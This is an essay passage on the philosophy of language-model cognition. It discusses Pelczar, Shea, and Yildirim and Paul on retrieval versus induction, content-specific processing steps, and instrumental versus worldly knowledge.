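Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, holds that a system with the same input-output properties as a brain has the same cognitive properties, whatever happens in between. He imagines replacing someone's brain with a huge set of spreadsheets that convert each state of the senses into the right bodily response and then open the next sheet. On this view, the difference between retrieval and induction would matter to cognition only if they led to different outputs. They would for some inputs, because a strict retriever fails on tasks outside the set it can retrieve from.

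Pelczar extends the argument to consciousness, though with a weaker link. He holds that laws of nature tie conscious experience to input-output properties, and infers that conscious machines are closer than most people realise. He doesn't think we can yet judge whether existing language models are cognitive agents. According to Pelczar, Block now believes that biology contributes something to consciousness that no pattern of processing could replace. If Block is right, neither retrieval nor induction could make a language model conscious.

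### Steps that depend on content

Nicholas Shea's *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of processing step. A step is content-specific if it leads to true conclusions only because of the particular contents involved. For example, the step from "dog" to "barks" works for dogs but not for parrots. A non-content-specific step works in the same way on any input. If a system concludes that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal, it should also conclude that Oleg is skittish if he is a meerkat and all meerkats are skittish.

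On this definition, going from "hot" to "cold" is content-specific, because that step can't be used to find the antonym of "north". Spelling a word backwards is non-content-specific, at least if the model uses one procedure for every string, and so is attaching "-nak". Shea's distinction is therefore closer to the difference between stored and computed outputs than to that between retrieval and induction, since a model can retrieve a function that applies the same steps to every input or induce one that relies on memorised facts.

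Shea describes GPT-3's learning from examples as content-specific. He thinks the network treats the examples and the query as one long input, and has learned suitable responses to a vast range of such inputs. This gives quick answers but takes a lot of training and a very large number of weights. He doesn't regard the whole network as a lookup table, though, because later layers can reuse the result of an early step many times.

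The retrieval view fits this picture of a large collection of learned responses. For Shea, successful induction would suggest that a model had also acquired procedures that work on arbitrary contents, and he accepts that a network can learn such procedures. He considers it an empirical question which steps use learned responses and which use these general procedures. Later evidence makes his description of GPT-3 look too simple for transformers in general, since induction heads copy whatever followed a token earlier in the text, and Llama3-70B can track which of several random tokens fills a given role.

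But the steps in these models aren't always purely retrieval or purely induction. The states that tracked roles in Llama also carried information about the particular tokens, and in Llama 3.3 "+" apparently still triggered addition when the prompt redefined it as subtraction.

The distinction also depends on the level of description. Every unit in a network multiplies and adds in the same way whatever the content, so at the level of units every step is non-content-specific. Shea therefore applies his distinction to patterns of activity across whole layers, where the network represents things such as dogs and trains. This is reasonable, but it requires identifying what a pattern represents before classifying the step that uses it.

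### Instrumental knowledge

Whether a model retrieves or induces, it has to identify the task from the prompt. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) credit a language model with "instrumental knowledge" if it gives good answers to a wide enough range of prompts. They suggest that this ability may come from inferring the structure of a task and predicting words accordingly, as when "TL;DR" signals that a summary should follow. What they call "worldly knowledge" also requires a model that preserves the structure of the world, such as how objects respond to forces.

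A system might translate well because it has learned how phrases in two languages correspond, even if it has learned little about what the phrases describe. Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, now a very old model, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten attempts. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it chose the cube on the sphere in eight of ten attempts.

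They suggest that the model may have inferred a different task: comparing how plausible the phrases were based on how often their words occur together in text. The first ten answers fitted both this function and one based on physics, much as past sums fit both plus and quus. Only a new wording distinguished the model's two possible functions.

On this account, retrieval would be enough for instrumental knowledge, because such knowledge consists of identifying the task and acting on it. Induction would extend that knowledge to unfamiliar tasks. Neither would determine how much worldly knowledge the model had, since a retrieved function might include a good model of physics and one induced from the prompt might depend only on patterns among words.

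The evidence that Yildirim and Paul review is mixed. A small language model trained on moves in the board game Othello learned to represent the whole board, and its predicted moves changed appropriately when experimenters altered that representation. But this took more than a million training examples in a tiny world whose parts could all be listed. For colours, one study found a correlation of only about 0.2 between distances in language models' representations and distances in human perception. Yildirim and Paul expect that in most realistic settings a model's instrumental knowledge will contain only partial worldly knowledge. They add that partial knowledge is good enough for most tasks and requires less computation.

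Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject the proposal, partly because it treats language models as agents when they are only models. If they are right, whether a system retrieves or induces is still a good question about how it works, but neither answer would show that it knows anything.
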